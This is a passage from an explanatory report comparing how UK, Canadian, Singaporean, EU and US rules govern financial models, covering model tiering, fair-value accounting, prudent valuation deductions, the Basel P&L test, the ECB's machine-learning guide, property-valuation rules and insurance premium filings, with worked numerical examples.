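The UK equivalent is the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement that took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. The PRA first proposed to cover all banks but narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled which small firms would get a simpler regime. A UK mortgage lender on the standard capital rules is therefore outside the statement even if it values all its houses with boosted trees, although the PRA expects all firms to manage model risk.

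Once a firm is in scope, the statement covers every model that informs its business decisions, including vendor models and models unrelated to capital. It also covers the overseas branches and subsidiaries of UK groups. The PRA clarified in *LIAF01/26* (April 2026) that a bank need not meet these expectations to win approval for an internal model. The bank has 12 months after its first approval to comply.

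The five principles in the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, which is the statement's full title, cover:

1. identifying models and classifying their risk
2. governance
3. development, implementation and use
4. independent validation
5. mitigants, such as adjustments to a model's output or limits on its use

The PRA's principles are more specific than SR 26-2. The US agencies call an inventory common industry practice, while the PRA says that firms should maintain one. The PRA also expects validators to have separate reporting lines from developers, and at least one named senior manager to take responsibility for the whole framework. That personal responsibility gives the manager a strong reason to follow expectations that are not strictly law.

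The PRA addresses explainability through a model's tier, which is based on ratings for materiality and complexity. When a bank rates complexity, it "may also consider" interpretability and explainability, particularly for new techniques. The wording is mild because the PRA let firms choose the relevant factors after seven consultation respondents called the tiering principle too prescriptive. The PRA has since used firmer language. Its slides for a meeting with banks, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), call the two properties "key factors" in determining a model's complexity. A bank that ignored them when rating a neural network would find the omission hard to defend.

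The PRA's definitions differ slightly from those earlier in this report. The PRA defines interpretability as how easily someone can predict what a model will do, and explainability as how far people can understand its workings in non-technical terms. By these definitions, a good surrogate could score well on interpretability, because it does what the slow method does, but badly on explainability.

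The PRA expects documentation good enough for an outside expert to understand how the model operates and replicate its results, although its statement has no separate category for black boxes. For a neural network, that means keeping the training data, the code and the settings, including the random numbers used to start the training. Even a very large network's results can be replicated, but understanding how the network operates is harder, and the bank has to decide how much detail is enough.

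### Canada's E-23 and Singapore's AI guidelines

OSFI published its final E-23 guideline on 11 September 2025, according to Protiviti's *Strengthening decision-making with OSFI’s E-23 Model Risk Management Guideline*. From 1 May 2027, it will apply to deposit-takers, insurers and foreign bank branches, but not to pension plans. Firms had asked for three years to prepare instead of the draft's twelve months, and they got a little under 20 months.

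OSFI writes more about explainability than the US agencies or the PRA. When a bank proposes a machine-learning model, the model's owner should consider how much transparency and explainability it needs. Developers follow explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and its possible effect on customers. Reviewers then check whether the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use, and at deployment the bank gives the explanations to the people who need them. A surrogate model for a trading desk could therefore need to be much less explainable than a model that sets mortgage rates.

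OSFI also asks owners to consider the need for alternative controls, especially for "black box approaches". It doesn't define these controls, but elsewhere in the guideline it suggests measures such as limiting a model's scope, making its outputs more conservative or setting capital aside against possible losses. For example, a bank that thinks its network could misvalue a $20 billion book by 0.5% might set aside $100 million of capital. OSFI doesn't prohibit any type of model, and it allows approval despite known weaknesses if suitable mitigating measures are in place or the people responsible justify the use.

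These controls do not lower the model's tier, because OSFI wants the rating to reflect inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. A bank therefore cannot cite close monitoring to rate a black-box model low-risk and then use that rating to justify monitoring it less.

E-23 also covers generative AI, because OSFI says the principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. A Canadian bank can therefore use one framework for the house-valuation system described above, while a US bank needs two.

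Singapore has the newest guidelines, which MAS issued on 7 October 2026, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) and *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026). They apply to all financial institutions and all AI. Tan reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management*, describes the 2027 stage as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 stage as covering controls over the AI life cycle and the firm's capabilities.

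MAS's November 2025 draft included explainability in its life-cycle controls. *Singapore*, a note on the draft by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says the required level of explainability depended on the risk of the use, including how far the firm using AI relied on it for the final decision and how much the result affected customers or risk management. If MAS kept that structure, firms have until October 2028 to meet the explainability requirements. A bank should check the final wording and dates on MAS's website before planning around them.

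| Guidance | Scope | Legal force | Words on explainability | Treatment of black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets; no generative AI or agents | Guidance only; agencies can still act on unsafe practice or a breach of law | One mention of "interpretability measures" | Banks may benchmark where evaluating theory is less practical |
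| UK: PRA, SS1/23 | Firms with approved internal capital models; all technologies | Supervisory expectations, with an accountable senior manager | Defines both terms; both can raise the complexity rating | No separate category; documentation must allow replication |
| Canada: OSFI, E-23 | All federally regulated institutions, including insurers, from 1 May 2027 | Supervisory expectations | Requirements at design, development, review and deployment | Owners consider alternative controls; no ban |
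| Singapore: MAS guidelines, from Tan and Baker McKenzie | All financial institutions and all AI, in stages from October 2027 | Supervisory expectations | In the 2025 draft, scaled to the risk of the use | In the 2025 draft, controls in proportion to risk and contingency plans for high-risk uses |

An international bank can fall under several of these rules at once. A UK group with a Canadian subsidiary must apply SS1/23 across the group and E-23 in Canada. OSFI expects the subsidiary to make its own rating of a model from its parent, because a model that is minor for the group may be critical to the subsidiary. Large euro-area banks also have a European Central Bank guide on internal models, which the next section covers, and insurers have separate rules.

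### Rating the same neural network for two books

Suppose a US bank with $250 billion in assets and $2.5 billion in annual pre-tax profit has trained a neural network to value options on shares, and reports these values in its published accounts. The bank is considering using the network for either a $50 million book or a $20 billion book of the same kinds of contract.

SR 26-2 contains no dollar thresholds for tiers, so the bank has to choose them. This bank scores exposure at 1 for a book below $100 million, 2 up to $1 billion and 3 above that. It scores purpose at 1 for internal information, 2 for values that enter the accounts and 3 for regulatory capital. It uses the higher of the two scores as the model's materiality score, because the agencies say either exposure or purpose can make a model material. A model with high inherent risk goes in Tier 1 if its materiality score is 3, Tier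 2 if it is 2 and Tier 3 if it is 1.

| | $50 million book | $20 billion book |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if values are 2% too high | $1 million | $400 million |
| Share of yearly profit | 0.04% | 16% |
| Exposure score | 1 | 3 |
| Purpose score | 2 | 2 |
| Materiality | 2 | 3 |
| Inherent risk | High | High |
| Tier | 2 | 1 |

The network is equally hard to explain in both cases, and the higher tier comes entirely from the money at stake. If the desk with the small book used the network only for quick estimates during the day and took its official values from the slow method, the purpose score would fall to 1 and the network would drop to Tier 3.

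Some of the work should be the same whatever the tier. Checking the network against the slow method takes only hours, so the bank may as well do that for both books. Other checks and approvals can be lighter for the small book. For the $20 billion book, the validator might build an independent version of the slow method to test its assumptions, and a senior committee might approve the network and review its errors every month. For the $50 million book, one manager's approval and a quarterly review could be enough.

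Banks often describe the size of a derivatives book by its notional amount, the face value on which they calculate payments. This can mislead, because a book with a notional amount of $20 billion may be worth only a few hundred million dollars. The example uses market value so that a 2% error has a clear meaning. A market value near zero can also mislead, because large gains and losses may cancel out while the model misvalues both, so the bank should look at the gross values too.

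Fixed thresholds also suit only the bank they were set for. A $1 million error would cost a small bank with $80 million of capital 1.25% of that capital, so the bank might reasonably put the $50 million book in Tier 1.

Ratings also go out of date as portfolios grow, and OSFI includes a portfolio's growth among its rating factors. If the $50 million book doubled every year, it would reach this bank's $100 million threshold after one year and pass $1 billion during the fifth. If a bank wanted to move the network from the small book to the large one immediately, it should not carry over the old approval, even though the contracts are of the same kind. It needs to check that the large book's maturities and volatilities fall within the range of the training data.

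Rating the network separately for each desk can hide the bank's total exposure. If 40 desks each used it for a $50 million book, every desk would report a low exposure, but together they would have $2 billion exposed to the same possible error. Both the US agencies and the PRA ask banks to consider this aggregate risk. This bank should rate the network once, at an exposure score of 3.

### Inventories that contradict the tiering policy

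A tier affects the work only if the bank records it correctly. In its October 2025 slides, the PRA reported finding firms whose model inventories did not match their own tiering policies. In the PRA's example, a policy might rate every AI model at least medium for complexity while the inventory lists AI models as low. The PRA did not say how many firms had this problem.

Banks use the tier to set the depth of validation and the frequency of monitoring, so a network wrongly labeled "low" gets a shorter review than the board agreed to, and the board's reports understate the bank's total model risk. A developer might make this mistake unintentionally by filling in the form before the policy changes, or by rating the network on how simple it is to run. The developer also has a reason to prefer the lower rating, since it means less paperwork and a faster launch.

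A bank can easily find the contradiction in the PRA's example by filtering its inventory for machine-learning models with a low complexity rating. Under that policy, there should be none. This check works only if the inventory records the modelling technique, which OSFI's minimum fields don't include. The PRA also expects validators to reassess each model's tier independently, so the developer's first rating shouldn't be final.

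A good inventory entry also helps people notice when a model's use has changed. OSFI's list includes the model's owner, version, data sources, dependencies, limitations, approved uses and next review date. The PRA adds a comparison of intended and actual use, and the operating boundaries within which the bank expects the model to perform acceptably. For the options network, the entry might record the version of the slow method that the network depends on, the range of volatilities in its training data (10% to 60%), and the bank's approval to use it for one book of up to $60 million. If the book then grows to $90 million, or volatility reaches 70%, anyone who compares the entry with the current figures can see that the approval no longer covers the desk's use of the model.

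## Rules for values used in accounts, capital and mortgage lending

A US bank can depart from SR 26-2 without breaking any law, and many UK banks fall outside SS1/23. But binding rules apply to the values a bank reports in its accounts and capital returns, whatever the model's tier. Suppose a bank pays €10.0 million for an eight-year option on a share, values it with a neural-network surrogate, and reports it at €10.6 million at the end of the year. The accounting rules require this figure to be a fair market price, and the capital rules also require the bank to estimate how much lower the price could reasonably be.

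### Fair value and unobservable inputs

The international accounting standard IFRS 13 and its US counterpart, ASC 820, define fair value in nearly the same words. It is the price at which the bank could sell the asset, or transfer the liability, in an orderly market transaction on the measurement date. Both standards sort the inputs to a valuation into three levels:

- Level 1: quoted prices for the identical item in an active market
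- Level 2: other inputs that people can observe directly or indirectly, such as an interest-rate curve
- Level 3: unobservable inputs

The whole valuation takes the level of its lowest significant input, so a single important Level 3 input puts the option in Level 3.

The standards define inputs as the assumptions that market participants would use to price the item. A buyer would need to assume how volatile the share will be over eight years, so if options on the share trade only up to three years ahead, that volatility is the unobservable input. A network's weights are not inputs, because buyers have no view on individual weights. They are part of the valuation technique, which the bank has to describe, but it does not have to list every weight.

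The question is harder when a network estimates the eight-year volatility from quotes on shorter options. IFRS 13 gives a similar example of a three-year option on a share whose one-year and two-year options trade. The extrapolated volatility counts as Level 2 only if market data corroborate it for substantially the whole term. A bank therefore can't claim Level 2 just because every quote it fed into the network was observable. Some networks price a contract directly from its terms, without estimating a volatility. The bank would then probably have to work out what volatility the price implies to have something meaningful to disclose.

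If the bank paid fair value for the option and will later value it using unobservable inputs, both standards also require it to calibrate its technique to reproduce the purchase price on the first day. Suppose the network gives €10.3 million at a volatility of 30%, and each percentage point of volatility adds €150,000. The bank can lower the volatility to 28% to match the €10.0 million it paid. It could instead retrain the network to produce that price, but that might change the values of other options for reasons that would be hard to see.

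If a bank buys a financial instrument for €300,000 less than it believes the instrument is worth, IFRS 9, the international standard for financial instruments, requires it to defer that gain when the valuation relies on unobservable data. US standards have no equivalent restriction on reporting the gain as profit immediately.

For Level 3 values, the bank must publish figures for its significant unobservable inputs. ASC 820 requires public companies to give the range and weighted average, for example volatilities from 24% to 33% with an average of 28%. If switching to other reasonably possible assumptions would significantly change the value of financial instruments, IFRS 13 also requires the bank to disclose the effect. If volatility could reasonably be three percentage points higher or lower, the option's value could rise or fall by about €450,000. The bank can calculate this by changing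 the input and running the network again, so it can meet the requirement even if nobody can interpret the model.

### What an auditor has to test

Auditors follow ISA 540 in most countries and AS 2501 for companies listed in the US. Both standards let the auditor test an estimate by looking at what happened after the reporting date, testing how the bank produced it, making an independent estimate, or combining these methods.

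If the bank sells the option two weeks after year-end for €10.5 million, the sale is strong evidence of its year-end value, provided the market hasn't moved much since. Without a sale, the auditor can value the option with another model, which tests the number in the accounts without explaining how the network works. If the auditor's evidence supports only values from €10.0 million to €10.4 million, the auditor would count at least €200,000 of the €10.6 million as a misstatement under ISA 540.

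Testing the bank's own process takes more work. The auditor must assess the method, data and significant assumptions and, if the model is complex, consider whether its design suits the purpose of the measurement. For a surrogate, this could mean confirming that the bank ran the approved version, tracing the contract terms into it, and revaluing a sample of year-end positions with the slow method. The auditor must then also examine the slow method's assumptions.

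Neither auditing standard requires a Shapley value or any other particular explanation. But an auditor can't accept a value just because the vendor is reputable or the network did well in the bank's own tests. If a vendor won't disclose its method and the auditor can't produce an independent estimate, the auditor may have too little evidence to sign off the value. This problem is most serious for a large Level 3 position with no comparable trades.

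### Price verification and the deduction for model risk

EU and UK banks must have someone independent of the trading desk check market prices and model inputs at least once a month. This is independent price verification, the control JPMorgan needed in 2012. For the option, the control team might find that other dealers put the eight-year volatility at 28.5%, while the desk uses 29%, a difference worth €75,000. However, putting 28.5% into the desk's own network checks only the volatility. To check the network as well, the team needs outside prices for similar options.

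*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016) requires a formal verification process and a yearly review of how valuation models perform. Banks must also set thresholds, based on market data, for deciding when a model is no longer reliable enough, and check whether prices from new trades cast doubt on existing valuations.

The same regulation requires banks to calculate a "prudent value", which is usually below fair value, and under the capital rules they must deduct the difference from their highest-quality capital. Part of the deduction covers model risk. Where possible, a bank calculates this part by valuing the position with a range of appropriate alternative models and finding the price at which it is 90% confident it could sell or do better.

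Suppose eleven equally plausible models value the option at 9.5, 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4, 10.5, 10.6, 10.7 and 11.2 million euros. Ten of the eleven, or 91%, give €9.8 million or more, so the bank could take €9.8 million as the prudent value. The average is €10.3 million.

The bank doesn't deduct the full €0.8 million between fair value and prudent value, because its positions are unlikely to all turn out badly at once. The regulation offers two formulas, both with an aggregation factor of 50%:

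- Method 1: 50% × (10.6 − 9.8) = €0.40 million
- Method 2: 10.6 − (50% × 10.3) − (50% × 9.8) = €0.55 million, with a minimum of zero

Method 2 gives a larger amount here because the bank's value is above the average of the models. If the bank carried the option at €10.3 million, both methods would give €0.25 million. The bank then adds up the results for all its positions. The factor was temporarily 66% in 2020, so examples that use 66% are out of date. The European Banking Authority consulted on changes to the regulation in January 2025, so a bank should check for amendments before relying on these formulas.

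The choice of alternative models matters more than the choice of formula. The European Commission's text refers to the different models and calibrations that market participants use, so the bank needs models with different assumptions, such as different ways for volatility to move. Retraining the same surrogate eleven times measures only the randomness of training. It might give values between €10.58 million and €10.62 million, which would make the deduction almost nothing. Uncertainty about market inputs, including the eight-year volatility, goes into a separate part of the deduction.

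The 50% factor is also generous for a bank that uses one model for all its positions, since one wrong assumption could affect them all at once.

If a bank can't produce a range of models, it may use expert judgement, considering the product's complexity and the risks it can't hedge. It must tell its supervisor that it is doing so and check every year that the method is prudent enough. If it can't use expert judgement either, it must use a much harsher fallback, which for a derivative deducts all of the unrealised profit plus 10% of the notional amount. If the option has a notional amount of €40 million, the deduction is €4.6 million, more than eight times the larger of the two results above.

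A bank with less than €15 billion of fair-valued assets and liabilities, counted mostly without netting, may skip this calculation and deduct 0.1% of the total instead. For this option, the deduction is about €10,600, whether the bank values it with a textbook formula or a neural network.

The UK kept the European Commission regulation in its own law after leaving the EU. The PRA has been replacing inherited EU rules with its own, so UK banks should also check its rulebook. Under US capital rules, banks with large trading books must consider model risk when valuing their positions, but the rules have no 90% test.

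### The Basel profit-and-loss test

A bank that calculates market-risk capital with its own model must estimate how much its positions could lose in many scenarios. With 10,000 positions, 250 scenarios and one second per valuation, the slow method would take one processor 29 days. Banks therefore have good reason to use a surrogate in the risk engine, which does these calculations, even when the front office values trades with the slow method.

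The Basel Committee's newer market-risk standard tests whether a bank's front-office pricing and its risk engine agree. For each trading desk, the bank takes the positions it held at the end of one day and uses each system to calculate their profit or loss on the next. It compares 250 days of results using two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two systems agree in ranking the days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. At 0.09, for instance, one system might show 40% of days below a certain level of profit and the other 49%.

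| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | And below 0.09 | From the bank's own model |
| Amber | Any result that is neither green nor red | Any result that is neither green nor red | Own model plus a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Or above 0.12 | From the standardised approach |

Suppose a bank has only one desk, which needs €60 million of capital under the bank's own model and €100 million under the standardised approach. The bank would hold €60 million in the green zone, €80 million in amber and €100 million in red.

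A surrogate can fail this test even if its values are very accurate. Suppose a desk's options are worth €500 million and typically gain or lose €5 million a day, but hedges reduce the desk's daily result to about €200,000. The surrogate's errors might also change by about €200,000 from day to day, which is only 0.04% of the options' value but as large as the result being measured. With normally distributed errors unrelated to the true profit, the Spearman correlation would be about 0.69, which puts the desk in the red zone. Halving the errors would raise the correlation to about 0.89.

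Errors that change with the market can make a desk fail, and they usually mean that the surrogate has the wrong sensitivities. A constant error does no harm because it cancels out when the bank subtracts yesterday's value from today's. A desk can also fail because the risk engine leaves out some market inputs. To find the cause, the bank can run the slow method on the risk engine's inputs for the same 250 days. If the desk then passes, the surrogate caused the failure.

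A bank can pass the test even when its values are wrong. If the front office and the risk engine use the same surrogate and market data, their results will match perfectly, even if the surrogate is badly wrong.

As of early December 2026, the test does not determine any bank's capital in the EU, the UK or the US. The EU has postponed its version twice. MFSA's *Regulatory Developments to Watch*, a bulletin from Malta's financial supervisor, gives 1 January 2027 as the new start date and mentions a further legal act on the framework. EU banks should check whether the final act gives them temporary relief. The UK's PRA has set its new internal-model rules to start on 1 January 2028, a year after most of its other Basel changes. US agencies proposed the test in 2023 but never finalised that proposal, and US banks still use the older rules based on value at risk.

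### Machine learning in the ECB's guide to internal models

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, which need its permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Its guide to internal models explains how it interprets the law when deciding whether to grant that permission. On 28 July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to the guide. The ECB (2025) aims for such models to be "adequately explainable" and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

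The ECB (2025) explains in its answers to common questions that the section covers models for credit risk, market risk and counterparty credit risk (the risk that the other side of a derivative defaults). It therefore applies to a default model that feeds the capital calculation and to a surrogate inside an approved market-risk model. It excludes networks that only produce values for the accounts and loan-pricing models with no role in the capital calculation. A house-price model could be in scope if its estimates feed an approved model of losses on defaulted mortgages.

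iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), a consultancy's detailed account of the guide, describes what the ECB means by machine learning. The techniques have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear relationships, or need large amounts of data, and are often harder to explain than traditional methods. Cornaglia (2026), in *The evolving European credit risk regulatory landscape after CRR3*, reads this as excluding linear models. Even a small pricing network would probably count. The ECB scales its expectations to the model's complexity and to what the technique does, so a bank that uses boosted trees only as a challenger should have less to do.

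The section's main expectations, as iason reports them, are:

- **Design:** The bank gives an economic reason for the model's structure and inputs, and shows that any added complexity brings enough improvement in performance.
- **Explanation:** If complex relationships make the model hard to explain, the bank uses suitable tools to measure how much each risk driver contributes, both overall and in individual cases. It documents why it chose those tools and what their limits are.
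- **Validation:** Validators test the model on data from outside the training sample and from other periods. They check whether the results depend too much on the model's settings or on chance in training, and they review the explanation tools at least once a year.
- **Replication:** The bank records the model's settings, the random seeds and, where it matters, the order of the training data.
- **Changes:** The bank generally treats a switch from a mainly traditional model to a mainly machine-learning one as a material change. If a model updates itself, the bank must stop material changes from taking effect automatically.

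The yearly review of explanation tools goes further than any of the guidance in the previous section. The requirement is sensible because an explanation can be wrong even when the model is right. It also means that a bank that buys a Shapley-value package must still show that the package suits the model.

The test of whether performance justifies complexity works well for default models, because a bank can compare how well boosted trees and a simple regression predict defaults on loans from later years. iason mentions no minimum improvement, so the bank has to argue that the gain is large enough. The test works less well for a surrogate, whose advantage is speed rather than accuracy. The bank should probably justify a surrogate by the extra scenarios it lets the bank run.

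iason reports that staff should understand what drives a credit-rating model and use suitable explanation tools before they override a rating by hand. Frequent overrides may indicate that the model has a design fault or is too complex.

Cornaglia, who works on regulatory requirements for internal models at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes the machine-learning requirements as binding. The ECB (2026) has since said that its guides are non-binding and create no new legal obligations. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) adds that departing from a guide should not by itself lead to a supervisory reaction. But the capital law behind the guide is binding. For example, it requires a bank to document the circumstances in which its model does not work well. The ECB can refuse permission to use the model if the bank doesn't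 meet the law's requirements, so a bank that ignores the guide needs another convincing way to show that it meets them.

The ECB revised the guide again in June 2026, but only to remove material on an unrelated credit-risk estimate. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026) confirms that the machine-learning expectations remain.

### The US rule on automated property valuations

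A binding US rule on computer models that value homes took effect on 1 October 2025. Six federal agencies issued it in 2024 under the Dodd-Frank Act. It applies when mortgage lenders, including non-banks, or firms that package mortgages into securities use these models to value a borrower's main home for certain lending and securitisation decisions. Simple models are not exempt, but the rule does not cover models that a lender uses only to monitor its existing loans or that a licensed appraiser uses as an aid.

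A firm must have policies and controls designed to meet five standards:

1. ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
2. protect against the manipulation of data
3. seek to avoid conflicts of interest
4. require random sample testing and reviews
5. comply with nondiscrimination laws

The standards don't require explainability. A lender can use a vendor's secret model if it can show that its controls meet the standards, and the agencies set no accuracy target or sample size. This is reasonable for house prices because the lender can check the model's estimates against sales. But if a house is valued after it is listed, the model may copy the asking price and look more accurate than it is, so the lender should test estimates made before the listing.

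Random sampling can also miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose a lender compares 200 estimates with later sale prices, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 10%. The average error then has a standard error of about 0.7%, so the lender would probably notice if the estimates were 2% too low overall. But if only 20 of those houses are in mainly Black neighbourhoods, the standard error for that group is about 2.2%, and the lender could easily miss a 3% undervaluation there. The lender would need about 200 sales from those neighbourhoods to bring the group's standard error down to 0.7%.

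## Rules for insurance premiums and loan rates offered to customers

When an insurer or lender charges too much, the customer bears the loss, usually without knowing it, whereas a bank's own investors bear most of the loss when it overvalues a derivative. Lawmakers therefore make firms justify premiums and loan rates to supervisors, and often to the customers themselves. Supervisors want to know how the model treats all customers, while a customer wants to know why their own price is high and whether anything could lower it.

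### Filing a premium model with a US state

Each US state regulates insurance prices under its own law. An insurer that wants to set motor premiums with boosted trees generally has to file its new rates with the insurance department of every state where it will use them. Some states require approval before the insurer can charge the new rates, while others review them after the insurer has started charging them.

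The state's actuary receives a manual of rules for calculating a premium from a customer's details, documentation for the model, and a memorandum that supports the overall rate change with claims data. Arizona's insurance department (DIFI) wants the model filed separately from the rates, according to its *Predictive Modeling Checklist*.

In nearly every state, the legal test is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An actuary can check whether rates are excessive or inadequate from total premiums, claims and expenses, without understanding the pricing model. Suppose an insurer spends 25% of premiums on expenses and allows 5% for profit, which leaves 70% for claims. At current prices it expects claims to take 75% of premiums, so it needs an increase of about 7% (75 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.07). A 20% increase would look excessive. A 10% cut would raise claims to 83% of premiums,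 so the insurer would lose about 8 cents on every dollar of premium and the rates would look inadequate.

The third part is harder to check for a black-box model. In insurance law, rates are unfairly discriminatory if price differences do not reflect differences in expected claims and expenses. If drivers under 25 cost 50% more to insure, the insurer may charge them 50% more, but it may not charge two drivers different amounts if their expected costs are the same. To check this, the actuary has to see how the model uses each rating factor.

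The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, warns in its *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) that some states may consider limits on premium increases at renewal unfairly discriminatory, even though they are meant to help customers. Suppose a new model raises a driver's premium from $1,000 to $1,400, and the insurer limits renewal increases to 15%. The driver pays $1,150, while a new customer with the same risk pays $1,400.

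Lawmakers also ban some pricing factors regardless of what the claims data show. California doesn't let motor insurers use sex or credit history, although most US states allow both. The EU has banned insurers from charging men and women different premiums since December 2012.

### What the NAIC asks about boosted trees

The NAIC wrote its tree-model appendix for regulators who review motor and home insurance filings. The appendix groups its questions into four levels. Level 1 covers what a regulator needs to begin a review, and Level 4 is for serious concerns that earlier answers have not resolved. The list is guidance, so a state can ask for more or less.

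At Level 1, the insurer gives the number of trees, their maximum depth and the learning rate, and explains how it chose them. Depth is the number of questions between the top of a tree and an end point. The 500-tree model described earlier, with eight end points per tree, could have a depth of three. The NAIC calls a depth of eight or more extremely high. A tree with a depth of eight can have up to 256 end points. The learning rate reduces how much each tree changes the prediction. If a tree would otherwise add $50 for a group of drivers, a learning rate of 0.1 means it adds only $5, and later trees can add the rest. Learning rates of 0.20 or less are common.

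These settings help the actuary look for overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. If the error on unseen data stops falling after 300 trees, the actuary should ask why the insurer used 500.

For every variable, the insurer must also supply at least one plot showing how predicted claims change with it, and a sensible reason for the pattern. The NAIC accepts several kinds of plot, including those based on Shapley values. It does not expect proof that a variable causes claims, but recommends more scrutiny when the insurer has no rational explanation. Asking for a reason helps catch obvious mistakes, such as predicted claims that fall as annual mileage rises, but is less effective against subtle ones, because people can think of a plausible reason for almost any curve.

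At Level 2, the regulator can ask for five to ten sample customers with the model's output for each. It can also ask how much every existing customer's premium would change, including the largest increases. Level 3 includes tests of whether a small change in one factor causes a large change in premium. If the premium jumps by $200 when a driver goes from 9,900 to 10,000 miles a year, the insurer should have a good reason. At Level 4, the regulator can ask which variables the insurer tested but dropped, and request access to the people who built the model.

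The documentation should let someone reproduce the premium for any possible customer. The NAIC suggests tree diagrams, a set of if-else statements, or a table of every combination of characteristics. The table is impractical for most models, since 12 factors with ten values each have a trillion combinations. A regulator can use the if-else statements to recalculate any premium exactly, but reading them would not explain the premium if the model has 500 trees.

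The NAIC estimates that insurers should already have more than half of the information on its list. About a quarter would take minimal extra analysis, and another quarter would take deeper work. In its training slides, the NAIC (2024) lists an appendix for generalised additive models, which give each factor its own curve, but none for neural networks. An insurer that files a neural network should probably agree with the state in advance on what to submit.

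Many state departments have few people who can review such a model, but they can ask the NAIC's staff for a free technical report. In a draft manual describing the service, the NAIC (2025) planned to save resources by concentrating on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors operating in at least ten states. Its staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and they do not test whether it puts any ethnic group at a disadvantage. A state that wants such a test has to run it or require the insurer to.

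### The NAIC's bulletin, examination tool and vendor registry

A rate filing covers one model, but the NAIC also wants regulators to look at how an insurer manages all of its AI. It adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 for states to issue in their own names, and about half had done so by late 2025. The bulletin mainly explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, and it lists the documents a regulator may request. It says an insurer should have a written programme for governing AI, including systems it buys. Mondaq (2023) reports that it also encourages insurers to develop tests for errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that regulators had moved on to putting the bulletin into practice by April 2026.

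The NAIC's examination tool turns the bulletin into a questionnaire. Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began testing it in March 2026. Its original name was the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and it is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The draft that the NAIC (2026) discussed on 31 August has four parts:

- **Exhibit A:** how many AI systems and models the insurer uses in each part of its business
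- **Exhibit B:** how it governs them
- **Exhibit C:** details of its high-risk models, including their limitations and most recent test
- **Exhibit D:** the data behind them

Under the NAIC's draft *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, insurers have to count generalized linear models (GLMs) as well as other machine-learning models, in separate columns. The NAIC includes GLMs because they can also cause unfair discrimination. A visible coefficient for postcode can discriminate as much as a hidden one. The summary of changes also lists a new question about how the insurer ensures that models which make or recommend decisions are explainable, but the draft sets no standard for a good answer. Another question is whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it.

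At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best suggested looking at what an insurer did when its monitoring found a problem, such as changing a threshold, restricting the model or adding human review. Imsirovic considered a dashboard weak evidence of control if it never led to any changes. This is a good test because a written policy is much easier to produce than a record of acting on it.

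Insurers have resisted the tool (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*), while consumer advocates have called the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance" (Hilton, 2025, *Switching Sides*). Some states could make participation mandatory, and states would rely on their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential, according to Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The working group planned to consider a final version in November 2026, so an insurer should confirm which version its state uses. Separately, the California Department of Insurance is asking insurers about their use of AI and plans a public workshop (Insurance Journal, 2026, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*).

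The NAIC is working separately on vendors, which state regulators do not usually supervise directly. In December 2025, the NAIC (2025) published a first draft that relied on vendor registration, access for regulators and model filings at each state's discretion. In March 2026, regulators agreed to start with a registry and a national framework for pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

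The July draft of the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) would make registration voluntary for vendors. A senior leader at each registered vendor would attest every year that its models comply with insurance law in each state where insurers use them. The draft's strongest provision would let a regulator stop every insurer in the state from using a model if its vendor, registered or not, refuses to provide information the regulator requests. Insurers would remain fully responsible for their prices and would still have to validate the models on their own customers.

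The NAIC has since revised the draft, and its *Exposure Document Index* shows that a version dated 4 November is open for comment until 30 December 2026. Insurers can write regulators' access into their vendor contracts before the text is final. Without that provision, an insurer could lose its pricing model because of a dispute between the vendor and the state.

### Discrimination testing in Colorado and New York

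A factor can pass the ordinary legal test and still raise premiums for one ethnic group. For example, if claims are higher in a mainly Black neighbourhood, a higher premium there reflects expected costs. Colorado and New York also ask insurers to look at the effect on the group.

Colorado's 2021 law covers insurers' use of algorithms, predictive models and outside consumer data, such as credit scores and shopping habits. An insurer breaks the law if this use correlates with a protected characteristic and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, beyond what the link to insurance costs can reasonably justify. Colorado first applied its governance regulation to life insurers in 2023 and extended it to private motor and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must document how they tested for unfair discrimination, what they found and what they did about it.

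In 2023, Colorado published a draft of a more detailed test for life insurers. Because insurers often don't record ethnicity, they would estimate it from customers' names and addresses. They would then compare premiums between groups, allowing for factors such as the type of policy. If they found a statistically significant difference of 5% or more, they would have to find out which variables caused it. For example, if comparable customers in two groups paid $10.60 and $10.00 for each $1,000 of cover, the difference would be 6%, which is above the threshold. Insurers should check whether Colorado has since adopted a final test for their type of insurance.

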